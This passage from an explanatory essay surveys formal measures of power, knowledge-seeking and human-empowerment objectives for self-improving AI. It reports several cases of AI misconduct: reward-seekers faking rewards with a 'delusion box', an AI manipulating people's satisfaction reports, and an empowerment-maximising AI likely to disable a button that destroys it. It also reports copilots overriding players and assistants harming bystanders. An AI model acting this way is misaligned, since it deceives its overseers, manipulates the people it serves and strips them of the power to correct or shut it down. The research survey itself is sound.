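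The obvious fix is to leave the dial out of the calculation. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* considers a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explicitly selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, using a "sensor". If the sensor registers diseases but not dials, the measure becomes sensible again. But whoever designs the sensor has decided which differences in the world matter, which is a large part of naming a goal. A self-improving agent might also redesign the sensor. If the dial turned smoothly and a better camera let the agent distinguish a thousand positions between each pair of neighbouring settings, the agent would gain about 10 more bits of empowerment.

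Empowerment also fits the program's instruction badly because it doesn't measure skill. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that it concerns how an agent could affect the world, whether or not the agent does. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position can make the same legal moves, so they have the same empowerment over the board. Either of the program's rewrites could greatly improve its planning and leave its empowerment unchanged. POWER has a similar limitation because it measures what the best possible policy would achieve, but Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that act less than optimally.

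### When can power be ranked at all?

All the measures so far rank every pair of positions or policies they apply to, and all need weights or a decision about what to count. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead assumes as little as possible about an agent's goals and asks when one position still clearly gives more power than another.

He describes a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gains power in his first sense if it can bring about every lottery it could before, and at least one more. In his second sense, its options expand in every direction, as they might if it got more money or computing power and became better at whatever it tried. His third and fourth senses are like the first two, but they let us swap the labels of the outcomes before comparing. Control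 over x and y can then count as more power than control over z alone.

Tarsney tests these definitions on an agent with randomly generated goals. The process that generates the goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of utilities, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. Such an agent is almost certain to choose more power under the second definition, more likely than not to choose it under the first and fourth, and at least as likely to choose more power as less under the third. However, each definition leaves many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could give these results.

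His proof uses two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. With the first, the agent can veto one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and the others have 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

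| | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants the veto to avoid the only bad outcome, and the second wants the boost to promote the only good one. The special outcome could be any of the ten, so neither agent's goals favour a particular outcome in advance. Treating all outcomes alike therefore doesn't tell us which position a random agent is more likely to choose. We would also need to know whether the process tends to produce agents that are easy or hard to please.

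This leaves open the possibility that an agent could have a complete ranking by power as its own final goal. Tarsney mentions one possible measure: for every set of outcomes, find the highest probability the agent could give to that set, then average the results. In the example, this comes to about 0.583 for the boost and 0.555 for the veto, so an agent that wanted a high score would choose the boost. But Tarsney proves that such a score can't reliably predict the choices of agents with other goals. An easily satisfied agent would have no use for the higher score. Like counting, the measure also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

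Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not be better placed to achieve any goal, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Even absolute power need not come from skill. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order without needing any skill.

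Under Tarsney's definitions, the program's two rewrites are either incomparable or tied. Neither can do everything the other can, because each loses some ability that the other keeps. If they were exact mirror images, they would count as equal once the labels were swapped. The definitions would favour an upgrade that improved the program's planning without weakening its other abilities, but Tarsney admits that such choices are rare because most actions rule out some options.

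### The simpler goals behind the measures

If a program had one of these measures as its final goal, someone would still need to fill in the details, and we could describe the resulting goal without mentioning optimisation power.

| Measure | What someone has to choose | What the program would want |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average over all targets | The candidates and possible scores | More tests, and so more computing |
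| Legg–Hutter intelligence | The reference machine | A policy that earns the most reward in a lottery of tasks |
| POWER | The reward functions, their weights and units, and the discount factor | A position that prepares it for an unknown goal |
| Number of options | What counts as a separate option | More options, however trivial |
| Empowerment | The sensors and the time period | More distinguishable sensor readings within its reach |
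| Tarsney's first definition of power | The list of outcomes | New abilities that cost it no old ones |

With these choices made, the first five measures give well-defined goals. The last doesn't, because it leaves too many pairs unranked.

The version of POWER that allows for imperfect planning is probably closest to what the makers of the program had in mind. Suppose the program now succeeds at half of its delivery tasks and half of its medicine tasks. The first rewrite would raise its success rate to 90% for deliveries and lower it to 40% for medicines, and the second would do the reverse. If the makers expect 70% of future tasks to be deliveries, and all tasks matter equally, the program should adopt the first rewrite, because its average success rate would be 75%, compared with 55% for the second. If they expect 70% of the tasks to be medicines, it should adopt the second. A contractor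 deciding which skills to learn before knowing the next client would need the same kind of forecast.

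## Knowledge as the goal

Knowledge helps with almost any goal, just as learning the trade prepares a contractor for whatever the next client wants. An agent could also want knowledge for its own sake, and Hollerith made a better model of reality one half of goal system zero. This is a first-order goal, but it is closer to the reflexive goal than making medicine is, because knowledge helps an agent get more knowledge, while doses of medicine don't help their maker produce the next batch. For example, an agent that learns how lenses bend light can build a microscope and learn about cells.

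### What free information is worth

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) names two forerunners of the argument: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the medicine-maker has to choose between two recipes. Recipe A yields 10 doses if a certain bacterium is in the vat and none if it isn't, while recipe B yields 6 doses either way. If both cases are equally likely, A is worth 5 doses on average, so the agent chooses B and gets 6. With a free test for the bacterium, it would choose A half the time and B half the time, and would get 8 doses on average. The test is therefore worth 2 doses. In general, if e stands for a possible result and a for an act,

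Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)]

The agent picks the best act for each result on the left side, and one act for all results on the right. An agent that has seen the result can still do whatever it would have done without seeing it, so the left side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal if no result would improve the choice. For instance, if B yielded 12 doses, the agent would choose B whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

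The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization, which means that after learning e it replaces each of its probabilities with the probability given e. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain. The theorem also requires that getting the information not use up anything the agent values or affect anything on which the success of its acts depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the conclusion is clearly false without such restrictions. A chemist may do better not to check a culture if the only way to check is to open the flask, which would kill the culture. The theorem holds only on average, so a misleading result can still lead a perfectly rational agent to a worse choice.

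An agent with knowledge as its final goal would run the test even when B yields 12 doses, because it wants to know whether the bacterium is there.

### Surprise and information

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent of this kind. It needs no teacher to reward it, since its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and gives each a weight according to how likely it seems. The probability it assigns to an observation e is then

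ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

where w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is how probable e would be if ν were true. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, gives the utility function of one of Orseau's 2011 designs as −log₂ ξ(e). An observation with a probability of one in eight is worth 3 bits to this agent, so it seeks out whatever it least expects.

In a deterministic world, an observation can seem improbable only because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so looking for surprises is a good way to learn. In a noisy world, an observation can also be surprising because it is random, and the agent learns nothing from that. For example, an agent might choose between a laboratory test that would decide between two equally likely theories and a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static at each glance. The test gives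 1 bit of surprise the first time and none after that, while the static gives 10 bits every time, so an agent that seeks surprise will watch the television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent that wants information. Its utility depends on how much an observation changes its beliefs about the hypotheses, which *AIXIjs* writes as

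information gain = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Here Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), which measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. Static doesn't change the weights, so it is worth 0 bits, and the agent goes to the laboratory. Orseau and colleagues show that the agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

A single observation can make an agent less certain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains language-model agents with an information-gain reward, attributes such losses to imperfect updating on misleading documents. They can also happen to an ideal reasoner, even though its expected gain is never negative. For example, someone who was 90% sure of a theory and is only 50% sure after a strange result has gone from about 0.47 bits of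 uncertainty to 1 bit.

These agents are mathematical ideals, but programs can approach them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, consider versions that plan for a limited lifetime and allow for every environment a computer could describe. They prove that some program can settle on nearly optimal actions if it runs for long enough, though we cannot know how long. More computing can therefore bring such an agent closer to the ideal, which gives it an instrumental reason to want better hardware.

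### Progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber instead proposes rewarding a learner for discovering patterns. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes a learner that compresses its record of past observations and earns reward for actions that improve the compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates this reward with the steepness of the learning curve and suggests that the same drive motivates infants, mathematicians and comedians.

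Suppose the record is 1,000 bits long. If it is random noise, the agent will almost certainly find no shorter description, so it gets no reward however long it studies the record. If the agent already knows that the bits alternate between 0 and 1, it can store them in perhaps 20 bits, but it gets no reward because it could already do that. It gets a reward of 980 bits only when it has just discovered such a pattern.

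Unlike information gain, this reward can come from thought alone. The digits of π look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. An agent that worked out how to calculate them could shorten its record of them without making a new observation. An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the calculation, because it had considered the hypothesis that these were the digits of π from the start.

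Schmidhuber's agent is close to having the reflexive goal, since it is rewarded for getting better at something. But Schmidhuber specifies that it must get better at describing its record briefly. Shorter descriptions rank higher, which supplies the ranking that "become a better optimiser" lacks. For a fixed record, the improvements add up to the difference in length between the first description and the last. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, and counts setbacks as losses, it just wants a short final description. When it can choose what to record, it will prefer data that look complicated but turn out to be simple. It might even write puzzles for itself, since Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity includes creating such data as well as discovering them.

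### Which agents would deceive themselves?

An agent that can alter its own sensors may find it easier to fake success than to achieve it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. The paper considers four agents with different goals.

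| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A reward signal among its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show the goal achieved | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Does not keep using it |

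The reward-seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to prefer using it. If the box exists with probability P, using it brings an average reward of at least P. Suppose the reward-seeker expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Not using the box then brings at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it gets the maximum reward of 1 when there is no box. Using the box is better once P is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is one-half.

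The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because the box can output only what the agent has put into it, so the agent learns nothing new from it. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally. Their knowledge-seeker looks for surprises, and their environments are deterministic programs. If the box could produce truly random noise, a surprise-seeker would have a strong reason to turn it on, but an agent that wanted information gain would not.

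Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can die. In a simple case, the reward-seeker's best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive, because the reward-seeker can keep its faked reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive and becomes more timid, but it learns nothing from survival alone. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

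That is too strong, because many other goals also give an agent reason to avoid deceiving itself. Their goal-seeker uses the box because its goal concerns what it observes, whereas the medicine-maker wants actual medicine. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to their argument, recommends defining utility on the agent's model of the world. The medicine-maker would then see that the box produces no doses. This requires an accurate model, but the reply adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. An agent that avoids deceiving itself may still do a lot of damage to find something out.

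### Running out of things to learn

Suppose an information-seeker has eight hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Its gains have to add up to the total fall in its uncertainty, so it can never gain more than 3 bits in total.

A skilled agent chooses experiments that split the remaining hypotheses in half, and gains 1 bit from each of three experiments. A clumsy agent tests the hypotheses one at a time and needs about 4.4 experiments on average. With no deadline and no discounting, both methods are worth 3 bits, so an agent has no reason to prefer the faster one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the skilled method is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71 bits, and the clumsy one about 2.34. If the clumsy agent could learn the skilled method by delaying its experiments for one period, it should, because it would then gain 0.9 × 2.71, or 2.44 bits. If learning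 took two periods, the total would fall to 2.20, and the agent should begin its experiments at once.

Once the information-seeker has identified the true hypothesis, further observations have no value to it, nor does a faster computer or a better way of designing experiments. It is then indifferent between all its options, whereas the medicine-maker would use what it had learned and an agent with the reflexive goal would keep improving itself. The goal of knowledge is well-defined here, but it differs from the reflexive goal.

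A longer list of hypotheses doesn't always give the agent more to learn. An infinite list with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of only 2 bits. If the weights shrink slowly enough, the entropy is infinite, so there is no limit to what the agent can expect to learn. Even then, the true hypothesis has some particular weight, so a finite amount of evidence is enough to make the agent certain of it. If that weight is one in a million, the agent needs about 20 bits.

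The agent may never finish learning. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Waiting until Wednesday can refute it, but not the version that names the following Tuesday. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to emeralds staying green forever, 1/4 to their turning blue in the first week, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Checking an emerald is expected to yield about 0.81 bits of information in the first week but only about 0.006 in the eleventh, if all have been green until then. Some uncertainty always remains, but it is soon so small that hardly any improvement in the agent's methods would be worth a delay.

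### Who chooses the questions?

Human inquiry seems more open-ended than this, because answers raise new questions. A better telescope reveals moons that nobody had thought to ask about. But in the formal model, every hypothesis is on the list from the start, and observations can only change the weights. Adding a hypothesis changes what the agent wants to know. If the agent could add questions without counting the new uncertainty as a loss, it could give itself 3 more bits to gain whenever it liked, by wondering which of eight identical boxes contains a pebble.

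The choice of list of hypotheses also determines what counts as noise. Suppose thirty coins lie in a sealed box. One designer gives an agent a single hypothesis, that each coin shows heads with probability 1/2. Another gives an agent 2³⁰ equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible arrangement of the coins. The two agents make the same predictions about what they will see. When the box is opened, the first sees only noise and gains 0 bits, while the second gains 30. *AIXIjs* calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", and in this example that choice accounts for the entire 30-bit difference.

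If the second agent thought a drug had an even chance of curing a disease, it would also value the thirty coins thirty times as much as learning whether the drug cures it. Information gain, like empowerment, depends on the number of bits and not on what they are about. Schmidhuber's agent would ignore the coins in both cases, because it can't compress a typical arrangement of them, but it would also value an elegant wallpaper pattern more than an untidy fact about a drug.

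Designers can give some questions more weight than others. The program with two possible rewrites could then choose between them, since the one better at designing medicines would probably be more useful for questions about chemistry. If the designers chose the questions because they wanted cures, they would be treating knowledge as a means, even though the program treated it as an end.

An instruction to understand the universe has this gap too, because it doesn't specify whether a theory of gravity matters more than a complete list of the grains of sand on Boracay. A system that followed it would have reason to improve itself whenever better methods would answer its questions sooner or settle ones it otherwise couldn't, but no reason to want an upgrade that brought no answers.

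### Exploring and surviving

Some experiments can destroy the experimenter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that want reward and have to explore to find it. They call such an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually approach the best available from its position at the time. If, as they assume, the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, an agent that meets the stronger version of this standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that had no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal capacity.

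The proof relies on the possibility that an action that has always failed will succeed next time. Suppose an agent has tried something a thousand times without success and gives up. In one possible environment, everything so far would have been the same, but the next attempt would have brought maximal reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every environment therefore has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

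An agent that only maximises its expected reward can avoid this by giving up. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 but may at some point start giving 1. At first, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If that action has still given no reward at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again and misses the higher reward if it becomes available later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

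The theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It has reason to be careful because a dead agent learns nothing, but it can avoid only the traps that its hypotheses predict. Some of the reward-seekers that Cohen and colleagues discuss use the information-seeker's method for short bursts of exploration, and these agents do end up destroyed or incapacitated. Each burst counts only the information gained before it ends, so the agent can ignore a trap at the very end when it plans the burst.

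The knowledge-seeker avoids destruction only while it expects to learn more by surviving. Suppose it has three questions worth 1 bit each. It can answer two safely, but the third requires a test that destroys the agent just after it reads the result. It will answer the safe questions first and then run the deadly test, because it would have nothing more to learn by staying alive. If it expected new questions worth more than 1 bit after discounting, it would not run the test.

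Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain by exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its next actions. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Mentee is safe only if the mentor is, and it may never find out about things the mentor never tries.

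Self-improvement can also be a deadly experiment. With eight hypotheses, the clumsy investigator would gain from spending one period learning the skilled method only if the upgrade had less than about a 4% chance of destroying the investigator. With only two hypotheses left, it would refuse even a risk-free upgrade, because a single test by either method would settle the matter.

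## Human wellbeing as the goal

Unlike the knowledge-seeker, which needed someone to choose its questions, an AI that wants people's lives to go well can choose its own, because a cure for malaria would help people more than knowing how thirty coins lie in a box. The same goal can also settle the choice between the two rewrites. If illness does people more harm than late deliveries do, the AI should adopt the rewrite that makes it better at designing medicines, as long as the benefit to people outweighs whatever they lose while it improves itself.

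The goal of human wellbeing can also lead an AI to try to increase people's power rather than its own. The two are easy to confuse because they often increase together, but one can increase without the other. An AI might become able to run every hospital in a country while patients lose all say in their treatment. A robot that unlocks a door for someone and then leaves has increased that person's power but not its own.

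### What the AI must know about wellbeing

To compare upgrades by their effect on wellbeing, an AI needs some idea of what wellbeing is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) sets out several rival theories. Hedonic theories identify a good life with happiness, and conative theories with getting what one wants. Perfectionist theories stress developing virtues, while objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The paper recommends combining these theories, because virtues help people achieve worthwhile things, which bring satisfaction and happiness. The combination is plausible as a description of a good life, but it doesn't rank outcomes on which the theories disagree. For example, a drug that made lonely people content to be alone would improve their lives according to a simple hedonic theory, but not according to an objective list that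 includes friendship.

The AI need not settle this debate before it makes any improvements. An upgrade that halved the cost of treating malaria would be good on all of these theories. But an upgrade also opens up new ways of pursuing a mistaken idea of wellbeing. Suppose the AI measures wellbeing by how satisfied people say they are, and has time for only one project. Treating illness would raise the average score by 10 points, and persuading people to give higher answers would raise it by 5, so the AI treats illness. After an upgrade, treatment would raise the score by 20 points and persuasion by 50, so the AI would switch to persuasion. Its patients would lose their treatment, but the AI would count the upgrade as a success because the average score would be higher.

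Asking the AI to satisfy people's preferences doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, that they change, that some are anti-social, and that different people's preferences have to be combined. A powerful AI could also shape the preferences it is meant to satisfy, as Yudkowsky's AI did when it made its programmer want whatever was easy to supply. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment people have thought about and remain free to revise.

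### Who waits for the benefits?

The medicine-maker did not care who received its doses, so it could spend eight of its ten periods building. An AI that cares about people has to consider who will still be alive when it finishes building. Suppose 1,000 people need the medicine, one dose cures one person, and half of the untreated patients die each period. New patients replace those who die or recover. As before, the AI's capacity starts at 1 and doubles with each period it spends building.

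If all patients count equally, regardless of when they fall ill, the AI should still build for eight or nine periods, and it will cure 512 people. After eight periods, however, only about four of the original 1,000 patients are left. If only the original patients counted, the AI should build for four periods, after which it could cure about 36 of them. The goal "make people's lives go well" doesn't determine which plan is better, because it doesn't specify how to weigh people alive now against people who will need help later.

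An AI that kept the sub-goal of self-improvement but no longer cared about human wellbeing would keep building after the eighth period and cure nobody. It would take a hospital's electricity if its computers needed it. It would also have no use for evidence that it had misunderstood wellbeing, whereas an AI that still cared about people would want to correct the mistake.

### From wellbeing to opportunity

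Because wellbeing is so hard to specify, some designers instead ask an AI to increase people's ability to achieve whatever ends they choose. Several of them cite the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed in the 1980s. It distinguishes functionings, such as being well nourished or educated, from capabilities, which are the functionings a person could achieve. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says the approach differs from others in holding that judging the quality of a life by functionings alone is misleading.

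The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that Sen rejected happiness and the fulfilment of preferences as measures of wellbeing, because by those measures a contented slave would be leading a good life. He also objected to measuring resources alone, since a disabled person may need more resources than others, or different ones, to do the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what people can do with their resources.

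In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *[CA 02] The helicopter view* (2014), Sen describes assessing both achievements and freedoms in terms of what a person "has reason to value doing or being". Someone must therefore judge which options are valuable, rather than simply count them. Much of the technical work tries to avoid that judgement by having the AI expand people's options without knowing what they want.

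### Helping without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, the information measure discussed earlier. They calculated it from the person's possible actions. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but had no information about which square the person wanted to reach. With an assistant that increased empowerment, the person reached that square in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average.

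Other assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, this worked every time and took only 2.57 steps on average. But the success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. Expanding the person's options is therefore better unless the assistant can reliably infer the goal.

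Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot, which could not see the flags, shared the controls. It earned a bonus based on the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random continuations, a rough substitute for empowerment. The players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player's attempts to land and kept the craft hovering, where it was easy to steer towards any landing site.

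*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) bases its helper on instrumental convergence. If options are useful for most goals, then giving someone more options will probably help them, whatever their goal is. Roko started from the same observation, but he wanted to adopt the common means as his own goals, whereas this helper provides those means to someone who already has goals.

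The helper tried to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one test, it learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a corridor offers little choice of where to go, but one that looked further ahead stayed out of the way. In a more complex game that required two agents to gather apples together, the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward.

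More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to complete code as long as the original model could easily predict the next words, and to stop where the programmer would probably have a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would prefer this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. Its suggestions were about half as long, so participants may have liked them partly for their brevity.

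Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself, rather than a person, would be a general power-seeking agent. The mathematics could be almost the same, with the AI's actions in place of the person's. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that changing a sign in the objective would turn an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment into one that minimises it.

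### A measure of long-term human power

Because empowerment ignores whether people get what they want, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C(g), the chance that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what other people and the AI are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

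power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

They tested the measure in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside.

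Heitzig and Potham also designed the measure to limit how far an AI may sacrifice people's present power for greater power later. In the version they develop in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), with the simplest settings and a single person, the AI tries to minimise

Σ γᵗ × 2^(−power at time t)

Suppose the person has 1 bit of power, γ is 0.9, and each period the AI spends on self-improvement doubles the number of goals it could later put within the person's reach. Under these conditions, the endless builder would postpone its help forever. With human wellbeing as the goal, the sum is 5 if the AI never improves itself, about 1.81 if it does so for three periods before helping, and about 4.39 if it waits for twenty. The AI should stop after three periods because that gives the smallest sum. Limiting how much any one period can count rules out an indefinite wait,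 as it does for the endless builder.

### When more options do not help

People often choose to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only maximised the parents' options might try to prevent them from having the child. Keeping every option open forever would also defeat the purpose of having options, as it did for the players whose copilot kept them from landing.

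Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this problem because it includes the chance of achieving a goal. A robot that never carried out an irreversible order would leave people unable to achieve anything irreversible. A robot should still check that such an order is not a mistake. For a person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a discounted chance of success of 0.89 if the robot obeys at once. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

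The measure also reflects the fact that a longer menu can leave someone worse off. Suppose each wrong item on a menu is about one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as the right one. With 5 items, the person has about 1.8 bits of power. With 19, they have about 2.4 bits, which is the maximum. With 100, they have only about 1.5 bits, because they so often pick something they did not want.

A more serious case is an option that people might use to harm themselves. The AI would weigh the power they gain from having the option against the power they would lose if injured, and would provide it only if it thought harm very unlikely. It would treat an injury as bad only because the injury leaves someone less able to achieve their goals. It would ignore pain that left their abilities intact, although such pain matters on almost any account of wellbeing.

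### Whose power?

An assistant can expand one person's options at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on small grids, where a user and a bystander walked towards changing goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random, in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

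| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a passage. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by boxes, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user. The most harmful assistants were those that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, so the objective mattered as well as the ability. These worlds are tiny, and empowerment is calculated only three steps ahead, but the mechanism requires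 only that two people share a space and the assistant tries to help only one of them.

The obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues did this, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and there was no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone has to decide how much of one person's power is worth sacrificing for another's.

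Heitzig and Potham's answer is to give more weight to the people with the least power. They calculate 2^(−ξ × power) for each person, where ξ (xi) is a positive number, and the AI tries to keep the total across all people small. In their 2025 version ξ is 1, so a person with 1 bit of power contributes ½ and a person with none contributes 1. Taking away someone's last choice between two options adds ½ to the total. Giving unlimited power to another person who has 1 bit would subtract only ½, so no gain to that person can outweigh the loss.

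Large enough gains to two such people could still outweigh the loss. According to the 2026 paper, gains to k other people cannot outweigh it if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI would then concentrate almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

The total does not include the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI might do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. The AI would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether a growing gap in power between people and the AI is a problem if people are also gaining power.

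That reply holds only if the AI's estimates are right. If it overestimated how much it was helping, people would have less power than it thought, and they would also have lost the means to get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham warn of wishful thinking in the AI's model of the world and call for independent testing. They also suggest making the AI assume that it may start acting at random, or even try to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

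### Does human power need a further goal?

The goal "increase human power" concerns what people can do, not the AI's own optimisation power, so it is not reflexive. The AI has reason to improve itself only if people will be able to do more as a result. People also have their own goals, and the chain of purposes can end with one of these. For example, an upgrade might help the AI design a better irrigation pump, which helps someone grow tomatoes.

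The goal would become circular again if people had no such ends. If two friends each wanted only for the other to get what they want, an AI trying to help them would have no basis for choosing what to do, just as the pure power-seeker had no reason to choose between two doors. People avoid this problem because they also want other things, such as food and company.

But an AI that ignores what people want cannot use these ends to rank their options. It has to use a list of possible goals, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. If the list includes every setting of the useless dial, Heitzig and Potham's formula overvalues the dial just as empowerment did. The designers therefore face Sen's question about what people have reason to value, which they had hoped to avoid.

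Ignoring people's current wants has some advantage, because the AI can't improve its score by making people want something easier to supply. Every goal on the list already counts, whether or not anyone has it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI could still improve its score by misleading people about how others will behave, if the false belief helped them cooperate.

They also suggest a compromise, in which the AI gives more weight to goals that people seem likely to have and updates the weights as it learns. The useless dial would then count for little, but the AI would again have to infer what people want. If it became certain that someone had only one goal, increasing that person's power would just mean helping them achieve it.

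## Whether the goal survives self-modification

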